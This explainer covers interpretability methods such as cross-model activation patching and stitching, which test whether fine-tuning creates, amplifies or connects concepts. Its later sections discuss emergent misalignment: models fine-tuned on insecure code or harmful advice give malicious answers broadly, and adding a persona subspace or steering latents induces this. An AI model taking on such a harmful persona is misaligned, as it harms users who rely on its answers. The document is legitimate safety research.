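Suppose a model's early layers encode a concept with strength s, and its later layers give the concept a weight w, so that it contributes ws to the answer. If fine-tuning triples this contribution, it may have tripled s, which is a change in *encoding*, or w, which is a change in *readout*, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. If s rose from zero, fine-tuning created the concept, and if s rose from a positive value, fine-tuning amplified it. If s stayed the same while w rose from near zero, fine-tuning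 connected the concept to the output. Real networks don't separate encoding from readout this neatly, but researchers can test for the same differences by combining parts of two models.

### Copying activity between models

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activity during a run and measures how the output changes. As *Weight Patching* (2026) explains, the usual version takes the replacement from the same model given a different input. *Cross-model activation patching*, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, uses one input and two models:

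1. The experimenter runs one model, the donor, and saves its activity at a chosen layer and set of positions in the text.
2. The other model, the recipient, reads the same text, and the experimenter overwrites its activity at those places with the donor's.
3. The recipient's remaining layers finish the computation and produce an answer.
4. The experimenter repeats the test with the donor and recipient exchanged.

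Copying activity between models makes most sense when one was fine-tuned from the other, because the two have the same architecture and usually still use similar directions. Copying the activity at every position amounts to putting the donor's lower layers under the recipient's upper layers, which researchers call *model stitching*.

The fourth step matters because a swap in one direction is ambiguous. Suppose a behaviour disappears when the fine-tuned model's activity at layer 10 is replaced with the base model's. Sharma and Trivedi point out in *Representational Inertia* (2026) that fine-tuning might have changed only the first 10 layers, or it might also have changed later layers, but not enough to overcome the base model's activity. If putting the fine-tuned model's activity at layer 10 into the base model also installs the behaviour, the first explanation is much more likely. Sharma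 and Trivedi found that some behaviours took many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

Copying activity at one place also gives little evidence of how that place works with others. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) compared patching one place with patching two together in 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of those runs, the target interaction was over ten times as visible with the joint patch.

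To test a particular concept, the experimenter can copy only the part of the activity that represents it. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the concept's subspace, the base model's activity becomes

h_base + VVᵀ(h_tuned − h_base)

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied one concept's coordinates from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and the base model's accuracy barely changed, from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a few other directions, chosen because the two models' activity differed most along them, raised it to 73.0%. Fine-tuning had evidently improved something besides the concept's coordinates, but it isn't clear what, because directions chosen this way can carry anything that differs between the models, including the answer.

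### Where models learned to read "not"

Laubrock's work on negated statements is the most detailed use of these swaps to separate encoding from readout. The test had 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", one true and one false in each pair. Laubrock asked the models whether each statement was true and took log P("True") − log P("False") as the score. The sensitivity of the scores is

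d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives about 1, and a negative d′ means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. A model that always leans towards "False" can still have a high d′, because only the order of the scores matters. With 748 pairs, the highest possible value is 4.54.

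Probes reached 4.54 in all six base models. The models' own answers were very different:

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

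A second probe, trained only on statements without "not", scored −1.28 on negated statements in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. These scores suggest what went wrong, because the direction the probe learned seems to record whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. Laubrock didn't test whether the base models' answers followed this direction statement by statement.

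The swaps show that the improvement was in the model's activity at the positions after the statement, which hold the instruction to answer and the word "Answer:". Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activity at these positions into the base model at layer 16 of 32. On 300 of the pairs, this raised the base model's d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 for OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 for Apertus. Copying the base model's activity into the fine-tuned model lowered d′ from 3.20 to 1.07 for OLMo 2 and from 4.15 to −1.09 for Apertus.

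By the middle of the network, though, those positions have already gathered information from the statement, so this result doesn't show whether the statement's own encoding had changed. Laubrock therefore copied only the activity at the statement's words, at each of 12 layers, and calculated how much of the gap between the two models each swap closed. On 100 pairs, d′ was 0.34 for the OLMo 2 base model and 3.09 for the fine-tuned one. The swap at layer 12 raised the base model's d′ to 2.59, closing (2.59 − 0.34)/(3.09 − 0.34), or 82%, of the gap.

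| Model | Most improvement transferred to the base model | Effect of the reverse swap |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 82%, at layer 12 of 32 | Removed about 60% of the improvement |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45%, at layer 12 of 48 | Hard to measure, because d′ was at its maximum |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23%, at layer 14 of 32 | Hard to measure, for the same reason |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19%, at layer 11 of 34 | Removed nearly all of it |

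In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning mainly changed how the model encoded negated statements. The base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so seeing the question first doesn't fully explain the change.

In Apertus, fine-tuning mainly changed how the model reads out the concept. Activity at the statement's own positions transferred little of the improvement, while activity at the positions after it transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10.

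Results for the Gemma models were mixed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, layer-16 activity at the question and instruction before the statement transferred 90% of the improvement, so post-training had also changed how the model represented the task. The smaller model seems to depend on its new encoding of the statement, but that encoding was of little use to the base model's later layers. The reverse swap may also have disrupted the smaller model more generally. Laubrock found that stitched versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus did no worse on statements that these models judged about equally well before and after fine-tuning, but this control didn't cover Gemma. The Gemma base models also gave "True" and "False" only about a fifth to a quarter of their total probability, which makes their scores less reliable.

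### Correct and random labels for the readout

These swaps compare finished models, so they can't show which part of the fine-tuning data mattered. Laubrock tested this directly with another judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes usually distinguished human from AI texts, even though the models' answers often did not. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgements of news texts. The authorship labels were correct in one condition and random in another.

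On newspaper articles from outside the training data, d′ was 2.18 after training with correct labels and −0.06 after training with random ones. On textbook summaries, it was 1.39 and 0.03. The results of probes on the texts themselves changed little. The information in the labels, not just practice at the question, had therefore changed how the model used its representation of the texts.

However, training on the labels didn't give the model a general concept of AI authorship. On short chat messages, d′ was −0.58 after training on correct labels and −0.21 after training on random ones. The features that marked AI-written news didn't mark AI-written chats in the same way, so training had tied the model's answers to cues that could be misleading.

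### When late changes depend on early ones

Fine-tuning can change encoding and readout together, so that neither change has its full effect alone. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures this with an *upstream-dependence interaction*. Zhou gives a base model and its fine-tuned descendant the same text and finds the first token on which they disagree. The measured output is

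Y = logit(fine-tuned model's token) − logit(base model's token)

where a logit is the score that a model gives a token before turning its scores into probabilities. Zhou then combines the early layers of either model with the late layers of either model, dividing them at about 60% of the network's depth. With invented numbers, the four values of Y might be:

| | Base late layers | Fine-tuned late layers | Effect of replacing the late layers |
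|---|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | −2 | −1 | Δ_base = 1 |
| Fine-tuned early layers | 0 | 3 | Δ_tuned = 3 |

The interaction is C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base, which here is 3 − 1 = 2. The fine-tuned late layers have three times as much effect when they follow the fine-tuned early layers as when they follow the base early layers.

These numbers fit the simple model from the start of this section if Y = ws − 3 and fine-tuning raises s from 1 to 3 and w from 1 to 2. In that model,

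C = (s_tuned − s_base)(w_tuned − w_base)

so C is zero if only the encoding or only the readout has changed. The formula is also symmetric. A positive C means that the two changes reinforce each other, but it doesn't show that the early layers prepared a concept for the late ones.

Zhou measured C for five released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Replacing the base model's late layers with the instruction-tuned model's raised Y by an average of 0.759 logits when the early layers came from the base model, less than a third of the 2.439 logits when they came from the instruction-tuned model. C, the difference between these two effects, averaged 1.680 and was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.253 for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.534 for Mistral 7B.

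OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, behaved differently. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised Y by 3.430 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.275 when they followed OpenMath2's own. These late layers seem to make better use of something the base model already computes.

Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair received the format as an ordinary instruction, and the other received it as a made-up code. C was higher with the made-up codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. A plausible reason is that the early layers had to learn what each code meant. Fine-tuning therefore produced the same answers through different changes inside the network.

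C measures the combined effect of everything that changed, rather than the effect of one concept. Zhou also chose tokens on which the models disagreed. The interaction was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

### Distress before and after post-training

Swaps require access to a model's internal activity, but researchers can also compare what two models write. The main difficulty is that a base model may not respond to a chat prompt as an assistant would. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) avoided this problem by giving every model the start of a reply to continue.

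They took 20 replies, half to impossible number puzzles and half to other questions, in which the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B expressed strong frustration after users had repeatedly rejected its answers. They cut each reply at the first sign of emotion and also made a version of each puzzle reply cut after only 20 tokens. Claude Sonnet paraphrased these openings so that Gemma would not have the advantage of continuing text in its own style. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then each wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and a language model rated the new text for frustration from 0 to 10.

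The three base models had fairly similar frustration ratings, averaging at most 1.5 on the puzzles and between 1.5 and 2.3 on the other questions. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. When continuing the neutral 20-token openings, the instruction-tuned Gemma wrote highly frustrated text (rated 5 or higher) in 6% of continuations. The figure was 2% for its base model and zero for the instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

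The difference between 6% and 2% comes from only ten openings, all taken from conversations in which the instruction-tuned Gemma had already expressed distress. Still, the base models behaved similarly, so Gemma's pretraining alone is unlikely to explain its unusual behaviour. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Gemma's post-training data or intermediate checkpoints, so they couldn't identify what caused the increase.

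These ratings also can't show whether post-training strengthened a concept of distress or made the model more likely to express it. In a later experiment, Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer calm replies, using 280 pairs of examples, and the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. Changing only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as changing every layer, but changing only layers 40 onwards didn't work. Measurements in the middle layers also showed less negative emotion. This training therefore seems to have changed more than the final choice of words, although the original post-training may not have raised distress in the same way.

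### Insecure code and a security course

The strongest causal evidence concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) notes that the answers never mention the security flaws. The trained models still gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

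Betley and colleagues' main control kept the same vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Models fine-tuned on this version showed far less general misalignment, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to explain the effect. The new requests gave the code's author a legitimate reason to write it, so the code was no longer evidence of malice.

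This suggests that fine-tuning makes use of an existing concept of a harmful character. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the idea by identifying the concept before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote responses under a neutral prompt.
2. It then read each response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The words of the response stayed the same.
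3. Nadaf averaged the difference in activity over each response and found the four main directions of difference in each of four subject areas.
4. The four resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random ones. Nadaf fixed a shared subspace and saved it before fine-tuning began.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the subspace from its activity at every step, replacing h with h − VVᵀh. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to a broad set of questions from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

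The later layers of the original model could therefore already turn this activity into misaligned answers, so fine-tuning didn't have to create that connection. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by 36%. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards, though the later intervention may have been weaker.

Nadaf's result has serious limits. It comes from one model, which had already been through instruction tuning, so the subspace could have come from pretraining, post-training or both. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice it was trained on (its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero), so it had no narrow lesson to generalise. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The random subspace used for comparison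 was the same size, but may have carried a different amount of the model's normal activity.

The removal experiment also used harmful advice instead of the insecure-code datasets. When Nadaf fine-tuned on the insecure-code datasets, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, so the expected higher rate for insecure code didn't appear. In the first training step, the insecure code did push the model towards misaligned answers more than the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they had in common.

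### Evidence from other models

Vetter and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data amplified latents for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior.

Drake and Eberstadt come closer to showing that pretraining supplied the direction. They took a misalignment direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that both versions inherited a way of using the same direction from pretraining.

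They also found that misalignment depended on the training method. With the same insecure code, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, produced misalignment in 3.4% of answers, whereas training all the weights produced it in 0.3%. So the same data can lead a model to use an existing concept under one method and hardly at all under another. In some runs on bad medical advice, steering the model away from the direction during training increased misalignment, from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a smaller one. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that this steering pushes the model's activity past zero in the opposite direction, and training then compensates. Nadaf points out that removing a direction, as in the 14-billion-parameter experiment, is a different operation from steering away from it.

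Sharma and Trivedi copied activity from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct into a version trained on bad medical advice. At layer 20, this reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 35.6% to 5.0%, but the model's medical advice still scored only 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original model. The broad misalignment and the bad medical advice are therefore partly separable, although in most layers they changed together.

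An existing concept doesn't fully determine the outcome of fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity on test prompts before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variance. Different harmful datasets also produced clearly different patterns of bad answers, which indicates that the outcome depended on the fine-tuning data as well as the original model.

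### Created, amplified or connected

No single test can separate the three explanations. Removing a concept from the fine-tuned model should weaken the behaviour under all of them, so a successful removal shows only that the model uses the concept. The other tests give different results:

| Test | Created | Amplified | Connected to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the concept in the base model | Absent from every probe and dictionary | Present, but weaker or less often active | Present at about the same strength |
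| Steer the base model with it | Usually little effect | Produces the behaviour | Little effect, though it works in the fine-tuned model |
| Remove it from the fine-tuned model | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour weakens |
| Copy the concept's activity from the fine-tuned model to the base model | Works only if later layers can use it | Strengthens the behaviour | Little effect, whereas copying later positions or layers works |

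The claim that fine-tuning created a concept needs the most evidence, because crosscoders and probes can both miss a concept the model already had. Attributing the concept to the labels also requires a control copy of the model trained on uninformative labels.

Amplification fits emergent misalignment best. Vetter and colleagues saw the relevant latents become more active, and adding Nadaf's subspace to a model that had not yet had any harmful training produced the behaviour. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a simpler case, in which models had to identify who receives something in a sentence. Copying attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original strengthened each attention head's contribution to the task, and the heads in the original circuit kept their roles.

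Negation in Apertus is closer to "connected to output", since the base model already represented whether a statement was true and fine-tuning mostly changed the positions that lead to the answer. OLMo 2 doesn't fit any of the columns well. Its base model also represented whether statements were true, but fine-tuning re-encoded them in a form that the existing later layers could use. A probe at the last position scored 4.54 both before and after fine-tuning, so the change showed up only in the swaps.
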